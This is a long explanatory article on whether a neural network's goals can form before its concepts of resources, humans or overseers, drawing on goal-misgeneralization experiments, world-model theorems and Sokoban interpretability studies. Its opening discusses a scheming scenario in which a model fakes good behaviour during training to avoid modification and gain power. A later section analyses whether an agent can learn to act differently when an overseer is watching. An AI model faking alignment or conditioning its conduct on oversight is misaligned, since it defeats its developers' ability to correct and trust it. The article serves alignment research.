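# Whether a learned goal can form before the concepts it refers to

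## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. During training, a network can come to represent facts about its surroundings and can also acquire tendencies to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Both developments, and the order in which they occur, matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The question is whether a network can have a goal about resources, humans or human oversight before it represents those things at all.

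In some accounts of how training could go wrong, a model acquires a goal early, but the goal leads to harm only later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power, gives an example. Developers train a model to collect gold coins in short episodes. Early on, the model acquires the goal of getting gold coins over all time. This goal may do just as well in training as the goal of getting coins in the current episode, perhaps because the model doesn't know that other episodes exist. Later the model gains situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training and of how the training works. Only then does the goal give it a reason to behave as its developers want, so that it can get through training unmodified and collect coins freely afterwards. Before that point, further training might still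 remove the goal. One could call the goal dormant during this period, though the word can cover quite different conditions.

In this story the model has coins to deal with from the start but lacks a picture of the training process. It is harder to see how other candidate goals could form early. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring resources, because many real-world tasks require acquiring them. But a network early in training may contain nothing that represents resources, people, or the person who checks its output, and it is then unclear what would make any of its goals about those things. *Scheming AIs* touches on this difficulty in a remark about evolution: for most of their history humans lacked the conceptual tools to represent a goal like inclusive genetic fitness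 (roughly, the spread of one's genes), whereas a situationally aware model has the tools for any of the goals at issue. The puzzle therefore concerns the earlier part of training, before the model has those tools.

### How training changes a network

Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent. The procedure runs the network on some data and scores the output with a number, the loss, which is high when the output is bad. Calculus then gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

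$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The procedure repeats this update many thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, there is usually no correct answer to compare the network's output with. Instead, the network acts in an environment and receives rewards, and the updates make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely.

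The step depends only on the slope at the network's present weights, so gradient descent cannot jump to a better arrangement some distance away. As *Scheming AIs* stresses, it has to get there through tiny changes, each of which the gradient favours. If a small change to a weight doesn't affect the output on the training data, the gradient of the loss for that weight is zero. Goals and concepts are not part of the procedure. They are names that researchers give to structures they find in the weights afterwards, often by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals.

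### Goals, proxies and pointers

A network's world model is the part of its computation that represents the state of its environment and what will happen next. A concept is an internal variable that tracks some feature of the world and that the rest of the network can use.

Ngo and colleagues give a workable definition of a goal. A policy, meaning whatever turns observations into actions, plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and those outcomes are its goals. Their example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment from past observations and actions, another predicts the next state given an action, and the last predicts reward from a state. To act, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts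 where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and shifts its plan towards the sequences that score well. If the reward model has learned to respond reliably to some desirable outcome in the environment, PlaNet has that outcome as a goal. In a design like this the goal depends on the world model, because the reward model receives only the states that the other two models supply and can score outcomes differently only if those states distinguish them.

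Most networks do not have separate, labelled parts for outcomes, predictions and plans. Ngo and colleagues allow that a single network could hold all three implicitly in its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output), and they treat how far existing networks do so as an open question. They also consider a stricter definition, which requires a network to decide using an internal reward or utility function over outcomes, but they do not adopt it because it is hard to specify what would qualify. So even the better definition leaves borderline cases unclear, which matters most for small or early networks.

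A proxy is a cruder target that correlated with success in training and that the network pursues instead of the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rely on simpler features or because they are rewarded more often along the way. They compare proxies to the human concern for food and love, which evolution produced even though it selected for leaving descendants.

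A pointer is a connection by which the part of the network that chooses actions reads its target from a concept in the world model. Without a pointer, that part would need a second, separate description of the target, with its own machinery for recognising it in raw observations. Robert Kirk, commenting on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published as evhub (2022), thought such duplication unlikely. In Kirk's view, the target is a concept, or a weighted combination of concepts, that the network already has, so it is easy to specify.

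### Three grades of having a concept

It remains to say when a network has a concept. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria that experimenters can check. They cut the network at some middle layer. The first half, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, and the second half, $f_2$, turns the activations into output. The input is itself an observation of a world, by way of some process $\alpha$ such as a camera. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$ recovers from them a simplified description of the world:

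$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $w$ is the state of the world and $\varphi$ assigns each state its simplified description. A robot vacuum cleaner is their example: $w$ is the real living room and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. Researchers look for $g$ by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. Simplicity is essential here, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could do all the work itself and would reveal little about the network. The definition concerns only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the prediction of what actions will do to future work, so their "world model" is thinner than the one PlaNet plans with.

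They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. It counts as *emergent* only if no simple function could compute that description from the output, as one could if the task were to report it. It is *causal* if it helps determine some of what the network does, and *local* if it operates only in some range of situations. Their example of a causal world model comes from a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one.

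These criteria suggest three grades of having a concept, and "before the concept" means something different at each.

At the weakest grade of having a concept, the relevant information only has to be in the input. Text from the web is full of information about people, and Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of social and geographical facts, without any neural network. By this standard, a language model has the concept of a human from the first training step, so it never has a goal before it has that concept. An agent trained in a simulated maze with no trace of an overseer lacks the concept of oversight throughout its training.

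A more demanding grade requires that a probe can read the concept from the activations. "Before" then means before the first checkpoint at which the probe succeeds. That date depends partly on the probe, since a more flexible one may succeed earlier. The test also needs a control, because if a probe does equally well on a random transformation of the input, training has contributed nothing. Even with a control, success does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two blocks, where one block contains the world model and the second half of the network uses only the other. A probe would read the world model perfectly, although the world model would not affect the network's behaviour.

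At the strongest grade of having a concept, the network uses the concept to act, so changing the internal variable changes the action in the corresponding way. "A goal about humans before a concept of humans" is then close to a contradiction. If a goal steers actions through a variable that tracks humans, the network is already using the concept, and anyone who says the goal came first has to explain how else it could be about humans. Two people can therefore disagree about which came first in the same training run just because one takes having the concept to mean that a probe can detect it and the other takes it to mean that the concept affects behaviour.

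### What the CoinRun agent had a goal about

An experiment with the game CoinRun shows how hard it can be to say what a learned goal is about. CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents could still dodge and jump skillfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

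Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right. They think it plausible that the gap comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one that could not see the coin, and found that theirs missed the coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have attracted the agent slightly, but it was clearly not the agent's goal.

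The obvious candidates for the agent's goal are reaching the end wall and moving right, and Langosco and colleagues found a way to separate them. Their agent had two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from these estimates. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to move right, so training had not singled out one target even within a single agent.

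The coin was in the input, since the agent saw the screen. These tests do not establish whether a probe could have read the coin's position from the activations. The coin had little effect on what the agent did. It would be a stretch to say that the agent had a goal about coins and was waiting for the concept. It is doubtful that it even had a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, because an agent can habitually move right and jump over obstacles without predicting outcomes. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, calling a policy goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is an unoptimised device. They say that their work does not demonstrate an optimisation process inside the network.

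The goal an agent learns depends on the levels it trains on. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level would pursue coins anywhere. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this contrast to test intention, by putting the coin directly in front of the agent and checking whether it still travels to the end of the level. The agent with the standard training still does, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its journey. The agent with the varied training no longer makes the journey, so it intended to get the coin.

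A related agent shows that a network can represent something without pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues had also trained mouse-like agents to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese in the top right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these agents and found channels in its network that track the cheese's location. In some mazes, the agent still passes the cheese and heads for the corner. The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. But all these experiments were done on agents whose training was over, so they show which concepts and targets an agent ended up with, but not which came first.

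### Four views

One view is that the concept must come first, because a network can't have a goal about something it has no concept of. A second is that goals and concepts form together and shape each other during training. A third is that a goal can pick out its object by role, through a description such as "whatever the grader rewards", and the network can learn the details later. The last is that early goals are crude proxies, which training later replaces with pointers to better concepts, or which come to apply to different things as the network's ontology (the states and kinds of things it uses to model the world) changes.

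## The view that the concept must come first

Training can only strengthen influences that already exist inside a network, at least faintly. If nothing in the network changes when a person is present, the person's presence can't affect which action it chooses, so reward has no effect to strengthen. On this view, a network can't have a goal about its overseer until something inside it varies with the overseer. The best support is simple arithmetic about weight updates. A theorem about capable agents also supports part of the view, but less of it than one might expect.

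### What a reward can strengthen

Consider a network that chooses among a few actions. All its layers except the last turn the observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called features. The last layer gives each action $a$ a score, $w_a \cdot f(x)$, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_a \cdot f(x)}}{\sum_b e^{w_b \cdot f(x)}}$$

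*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses a policy of this form. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. For the action the agent took, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the weight on feature $i$ is $f_i(x)\,(1 - \pi(a \mid x))$, a result derived in *Seeing the Forest Despite the Trees* (2012). The update is therefore

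$$w_{a,i} \leftarrow w_{a,i} + \eta \, R \, f_i(x)\,\bigl(1 - \pi(a \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ the step size. The weights for the other actions move in the opposite direction, again in proportion to $f_i(x)$. A feature whose value is zero gets no credit, however large the reward.

Suppose a coin feature is 1 when a coin lies ahead and 0 otherwise. The agent can approach or retreat, and because all weights start at zero, each action has a probability of one half. The agent approaches a coin and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from the coin feature to "approach" rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the weight to "retreat" falls by the same amount. The next time a coin lies ahead, the agent approaches with a probability of about 0.525. When there is no coin, the feature is 0, so these weights have no effect and do not change. After many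 such steps, the agent reliably approaches coins.

Now suppose that the reward depends on an overseer. A shortcut earns $1$ when the overseer isn't watching and $-1$ when the overseer is. The overseer watches a tenth of the time, and the features have the same values $v$ either way. Each unwatched shortcut moves the weights by $+\eta v(1-\pi)$ and each watched one by $-\eta v(1-\pi)$, for an average of $+0.8\,\eta v(1-\pi)$. The agent learns to take the shortcut, and takes it just as often when the overseer is watching. If the overseer watched half the time, the updates would cancel on average and the agent would learn no preference. The overseer affects the weights in this way, but no choice of weights could make the agent act differently when watched, because $w \cdot v$ is the same number in both cases.

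Too few features can cause a similar problem even when each one is informative. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies agents that repeatedly choose among a fixed set of actions. If such an agent has fewer features than actions, there are some policies that no setting of its weights can produce.

An action score, like a linear probe, is a weighted sum of activations, so a score that tracked the overseer would itself be a working probe for the overseer. The argument can therefore be tested, because it implies that no action score can track the overseer until a linear probe on the last layer's features can detect the overseer. But if a red light comes on whenever the overseer watches, the probe could succeed using only a feature for the light, and it would be unclear whether the agent had learned about overseers or about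 lights.

People may acquire values in a similar way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), an article from the Center for Human-Compatible AI on a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. It cannot strengthen a thought that the person never had. (The genome poses a related puzzle, since it has to build drives towards things that the brain will represent only after learning.)

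The argument's main weakness is that the arithmetic above treats the features as fixed. In a deep network, gradient descent also adjusts the earlier weights that produce $f(x)$. If the observation contains some trace of the overseer, the reward that would make an overseer feature useful can also help to create it, so the concept and the goal might form together. The argument does rule out a goal that tracks the overseer while the features carry no information about the overseer, so the concept can't form after the goal.

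### What general competence requires

The gradient argument depends on how networks learn. A separate question is whether competence requires a world model regardless of how the agent learns. Many agents learn without building an explicit model. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an environment's dynamics may be too complex or require too many resources to learn explicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has learned a model anyway, whatever its architecture or training.

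Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the current state in full. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a probability $p$ that depends on all three but does not change over time. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. They do not assume that the agent is rational or plans ahead.

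They then show that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of every such transition probability, and that the error of the estimate has a limit:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most about 0.075. The bound tightens as $n$ grows, so even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

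The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The agent has to go to $s$, take the action, and come back, ten times. Its first action commits it to one of two outcomes, either that $s'$ comes up at most $r$ times or that it comes up more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two occurrences is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 2 or less, and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 3 or more. The experimenter raises $r$ one at a time, sees the agent switch at 3, and infers a probability of around 3 in 10. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

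Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the extracted models were accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

None of this shows that the model comes before the goal. The theorem is about a policy at a single moment. Applied to each checkpoint of a training run, it implies that an agent can't become generally competent before it has the model, but the agent could acquire both in the same update. An agent might also pursue something clumsily long before it is competent enough for the theorem to apply. More fundamentally, the experimenter gives the agent its goals, described in terms of the environment's states, so the theorem assumes that the agent can take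 in a description of the target. The puzzle, however, is how a network could have a target that it can't yet represent.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The information must be somewhere in the activations, since the actions depend on them. But the experimenter recovers it by giving the agent many different goals, and a simple probe might not find it.

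The bound is also weak for rare events, which is important for oversight. With $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the maximum error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0047, so the bound allows a model in which the event never happens. Intervention by an overseer who seldom steps in could be such an event.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound also becomes trivial for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities except that they lie between 0 and 1. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It may still have a predictive model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. An early network could well be closer to this case than to a general agent.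 The CoinRun agent's habit of moving right, for example, doesn't obviously need any forecast.

Knowing which action is best is still knowledge about the world, but much less than a full description of it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure this knowledge for an agent that maximises a single reward function, usually over many steps. Assuming that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, they prove that learning the optimal policy provides exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent trained for one purpose can therefore be perfect at it with a very incomplete world model, which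 might leave out most of the things people could worry about it having goals about.

The distinctions an agent has to make depend on what its tasks test. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows this with similar bets, for agents that may act partly at random or see only part of their environment. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side with probability $q$ loses $0.75q$ of the achievable success. Now suppose the better side depends on whether an overseer is watching, which happens half the time. If the agent's memory is the same in both situations, it bets the same way in both, picks the worse side half the time on average, and loses 37.5% of the achievable success. Any agent that does better than this must have a memory that differs between the two situations.

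That calculation works only because the bets depend on the overseer. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between two states if none of its goals depend on the difference. If none of a network's training tasks depend on oversight, the network can become competent at them without acquiring the concept.

An agent can also be good at bringing something about without knowing that it has happened. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that don't see the full state. The goals in this version still refer to the real state of the environment, but the agent has only its observations, so it may not know when it has achieved one. If the goals referred to the observations instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying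 world. An agent's success at something involving overseers is therefore weak evidence that its goal is about overseers.

### Earlier layers and earlier training

David Wheaton uses the layout of networks to argue for a closer tie between goals and concepts. His wider aim is to show that deceptive alignment, the scenario in the story of the gold coins, is unlikely.

A network processes its input one layer after another. Wheaton expects it to model the world in the earlier layers and make its decision in the later ones, since modelling the world after deciding would be pointless. The network would then compute its goal from high-level concepts in the world model rather than separately from raw input. Robert Kirk's remark that a network is unlikely to build a second description of something it already represents supports the same view.

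This seems plausible as an account of how a trained network reaches a decision, but the layers don't learn one after another. Gradient descent adjusts all of them at every step. The early layers start with random weights, and the last layer immediately begins to learn from whatever they produce. An agent could therefore settle into moving right before its early layers learn to tell a coin from an enemy.

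Even as an account of processing, the layer argument must be qualified for models that reason in text. Such a model runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, and each output becomes part of the next input. It can therefore reach a decision in its late layers, write it down, and then use that decision as it models the world again.

So Wheaton's argument supports the claim that a goal can use only the concepts the network has at the time. Whether the concepts existed before the goal depends on the training history.

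### Models that learn from text first

Developers of language models have largely settled the order by training in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. People, money and supervision appear throughout that text, and a model has to keep track of them to predict it well. For example, how a story about an employee continues may depend on whether the manager is in the room. The review-writing network with the sentiment neuron showed that predicting text can produce a concept that affects what a network does.

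Wheaton concludes that a pretrained model already has the concepts that matter for the training goal, such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, and that further training only needs to direct the model toward them. This means that $f(x)$ already contains information about supervision when the first reward arrives, so the weights can attach to the concept of an overseer just as they can to the coin. Language models therefore largely meet the concept-first view's condition, at least for ordinary concepts.

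One critic of Wheaton objected that knowing a concept and being steered by it are different things. The part of a model that predicts the world could perfectly represent what its developers want, while the part that approves plans uses something else. This is right, as the maze-solving agent shows. Its network tracks the cheese, yet in some mazes the agent walks past it. In terms of the update rule, a feature can be fully informative and still have a weight of zero. The objection counts against the idea that having the concept is sufficient for having the goal, but it doesn't affect the claim that the concept is necessary.

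Wheaton does need something closer to sufficiency, and adds the premise that training includes examples on which a model pursuing a proxy behaves differently from one pursuing the intended goal, so that the rewards favour the intended goal. How well the argument works then depends on how many such examples there are. If the proxy and the intended goal always coincide, the update rule favours whichever feature is larger. A feature with twice the value receives twice the change in its weight. The weight then multiplies the feature again, so the change adds four times as much to the score. A model that has the right concept could therefore rely mostly on a crude but strong feature and barely use the concept.

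Networks that learn by reinforcement from scratch, as many game-playing agents do, have no pretraining to give them concepts, so they start receiving rewards while their features are still close to random. Wheaton accepts that the argument covers only areas with plenty of pretraining data, and mentions robotics as a possible exception.

Pretraining may also leave out particular concepts. A language model can know what supervision is without representing the specific program that grades its answers or realising that it is the model being trained. Wheaton thought pretraining was unlikely to produce this kind of situational awareness, because most text on the web gives a model no clues about its own situation. This reason is weaker now that the web contains a lot of text about language models and how companies train them. But a model can know how such training works without recognising that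 it is being trained. It could start reinforcement learning with a good general concept of an overseer and begin to acquire goals while its concept of its own overseer is still forming.

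## The view that goals and concepts form together

Because reward also shapes the features that a network acts on, its goals and concepts can influence each other as they form. Some researchers go further and hold that neither comes first. In their view, an agent learns only the distinctions that matter to what it pursues, so its goals determine which concepts it forms, and those concepts in turn limit what it can pursue.

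*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) notes that hungry people tend to sort objects by whether they are edible, while people who are cold may sort the same objects by whether they produce heat. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who argued that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. Quite different objects are all cups to someone who wants a drink of water. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually specifies the possible states of the environment and then attaches rewards to them, whereas Amir and colleagues derive the states from the goal.

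### States that depend on the goal

Their account starts from experiences. An experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, $h = o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n$. An agent's policy and its environment together determine how probable each experience is, which gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal $g$ is a preference between such distributions: $A \succeq_g B$ means that distribution $A$ is at least as good as $B$. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equivalent, written $A \sim_g B$. The states are then the groups of equivalent distributions:

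$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all distributions over experiences, and the slash means that equivalent distributions go into the same group. Amir and colleagues call these groups telic states, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

Their example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and form a single state. If the same person also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the others form another.

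Probabilities make the division finer. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café and the walker prefers a higher chance of coffee. Choosing among all six at random gives a one-third chance of coffee. Always taking the same route without a café gives no chance, and tossing a coin between that route and a café route gives a chance of one half. The walker is certain to reach the park with any of these three habits, so they belong to the same state if only the park matters. If coffee matters too, they belong to three different states, even though the streets are the same.

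Real agents can't detect tiny differences in probability. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, therefore count two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than some threshold. But the distributions then no longer fall into separate groups. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a chance of one third is equivalent to one half, and one half is equivalent to 0.6, but one third is not equivalent to 0.6.

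Their worked example avoids the difficulty by using fixed cut-offs. An agent moves along a corridor for 30 steps and wants to finish in a region on the right rather than one on the left. Its policies are grouped into three states: those that favour the right by at least 0.1, those that favour the left by at least 0.1, and those in between. The experimenters then move the right-hand region slightly further away. The agent can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time, and the right-hand state is now too far from its usual policy. Their algorithm adds a fourth state between the two and ranks it between them in the agent's preferences. The new distinction and the revised goal therefore form together, but this algorithm was built to produce them, and ordinary training might not.

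The formal account gives only weak support to the view that goals and concepts form together. It calculates the states from the goal, so the goal comes first in the mathematics, and the definition does not address when an agent acquires either. The account also assumes that the agent can already tell a set of observations apart. Amir and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 paper that their approach in some sense "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining these sensory and motor distinctions. The 2025 paper also assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and sets aside how the agent acquired that model, which is half of the question here.

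The 2023 paper also applies the account to data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. Amir and colleagues looked for the goal that best fitted each rat's choices. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real ones put significantly more weight on large amounts and short delays, but not on one side over the other. This shows that one can infer a goal from behaviour, but not that the rats' goals shaped their concepts, because the analysis used only their choices and the outcomes.

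### Two weights that grow together

A very small model shows how joint growth could work in a network. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose that an object is always present in the input and that the network ought to act on it. Let $v$ be how strongly the network represents the object and $w$ how strongly its action depends on that representation. The object's effect on the action is then the product $wv$, which should be 1. The loss is

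$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - wv)^2$$

and with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes both weights at once:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1-wv)\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(1-wv)\,w$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so the outcome depends on where they start.

| Start | What it stands for | Step at which $wv$ passes one half |
|---|---|---|
| $w = v = 0.01$ | A faint trace of both | 48 |
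| $v = 1,\ w = 0$ | Concept already learned | 6 |
| $w = v = 0$ | No trace of either | Never |

In the first run, both weights start out growing by about 10% per step. Their product is still below 0.01 after 24 steps and below 0.1 after 36, but passes 0.5 at step 48 and 0.9 at step 59. The two weights are equal throughout, so neither grows before the other.

A probe that succeeds before the behaviour changes is weak evidence against joint growth. The representation $v$ passes 0.1 at step 25, but the effect on behaviour passes 0.1 only at step 37, because it is the product of two small numbers. If a probe and a behavioural test were equally sensitive, the probe would succeed 12 steps earlier, and an experimenter might conclude that the concept came first.

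In the second run, the network only has to connect an existing concept to its actions, which is much faster. The concept also changes as the network starts to use it, with $v$ eventually rising from 1 to about 1.26. In the third run, every update is multiplied by zero. Exact zeros are unlikely in practice because networks normally start with small random weights, but the result is the same if the input contains no trace of the object, as the gradient argument implies.

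The equations are symmetric in $w$ and $v$, so a network that starts with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$ also needs only six steps. Its actions already depend strongly on an internal variable that doesn't yet track the object. At the start, nothing ties the variable to this object rather than to any other that it could come to track, which is a reason not to describe this dependence as a goal that formed before its concept.

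The model leaves out a great deal. It has no competing features, so the network can't learn to rely on a proxy. It also has a known right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover by trial which actions bring reward. The weight $w$ only makes action depend on a variable. An agent's actions could depend on a variable without the agent predicting any outcomes, so $w$ doesn't amount to a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense.

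The most important omission is that nothing trains the concept except its usefulness for action. Many networks also learn to predict what they will observe. Adding a second loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)^2$, imitates this by rewarding the network for representing the object whether or not it acts on it. Starting again from 0.01, $v$ now passes one half at step 7, $w$ at step 13 and their product at step 14, so the concept forms first. Joint growth is therefore most plausible for agents that learn from reward alone, and less so for language models, which learn to predict text first.

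### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the kind of agent in which goals and concepts most plausibly form together. It learned from reward, without a built-in world model, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

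Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that label every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each label is "never" if that event won't happen again. They trained probes on the activations for each square and compared them with probes trained on only the raw input for that square. In the agent's second layer, the probe for squares where the agent would push a box upwards had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, while the comparison probe scored 0.

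They then showed that the agent uses these concepts. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they tried to make the agent choose the long route by adding the directions found by the probes to its activations. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts when they redirected the agent's own path, and in 56% to 81% when they redirected a box, depending on the layer. With directions from untrained probes, the average success rates were between 4% and 34%.

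To see when the concepts appeared, the experimenters saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each one. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint could solve if it had to stand still for the first five moves, since an agent that plans should benefit from the extra time to compute. The two measures were strongly correlated across checkpoints, and the agent began to benefit reliably from the extra time in the same period in which the concepts became readable.

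These concepts are about the agent's own future moves, so the result supports the joint view less than it first seems to. Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for every checkpoint because the correct labels changed whenever the agent's behaviour changed. An agent that moves more or less at random has no settled route for the concepts to describe, so they could hardly have become readable before the agent had consistent tendencies. A concept of an overseer is different because whether someone is watching doesn't depend on what the agent is going to do.

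The agent also never had to learn what a target was, because its input labelled every square as one of seven kinds, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. It received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, and 10 for filling all four targets, with a small penalty for every move. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent learns to recognise an object before or after it starts to pursue it. A benefit from extra time doesn't show when the goal appeared either, since an agent could favour pushing boxes onto targets long before it could plan well.

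The concepts seem to be more than forecasts of the agent's behaviour. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the trained network still often formed routes from boxes to targets, even though there was no agent to push the boxes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of another Sokoban agent with the same design, shows how closely such a network can combine facts about the game with its goal. The network's layers contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square. In 59 of them, high numbers mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move, usually in a direction specific to that channel. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The same weights therefore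 represent what a push does and build the plan. The main mechanism also appeared in four other agents trained from different random starts.

Yet the same network has eight separate channels for objects, most of which represent where the targets are. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels, including those for objects, reduced it by 10.5%. The network could work out the targets' locations again from the current board, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the agent can do without a representation of them. The agent's plans and its knowledge of moves share the same parts of the network, but its representation of the targets is at least partly separate. These findings describe the network after training, and a concept that formed before the goal could have ended up in the same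 arrangement.

A better test would use a fact about the level that doesn't depend on the agent's plans, such as whether a box is stuck in a corner. Experimenters could track when a probe can first detect stuck boxes and when the agent starts to avoid getting boxes stuck. They would still have to allow for behaviour lagging behind a concept that grew alongside it, as happens in the two-weight model.

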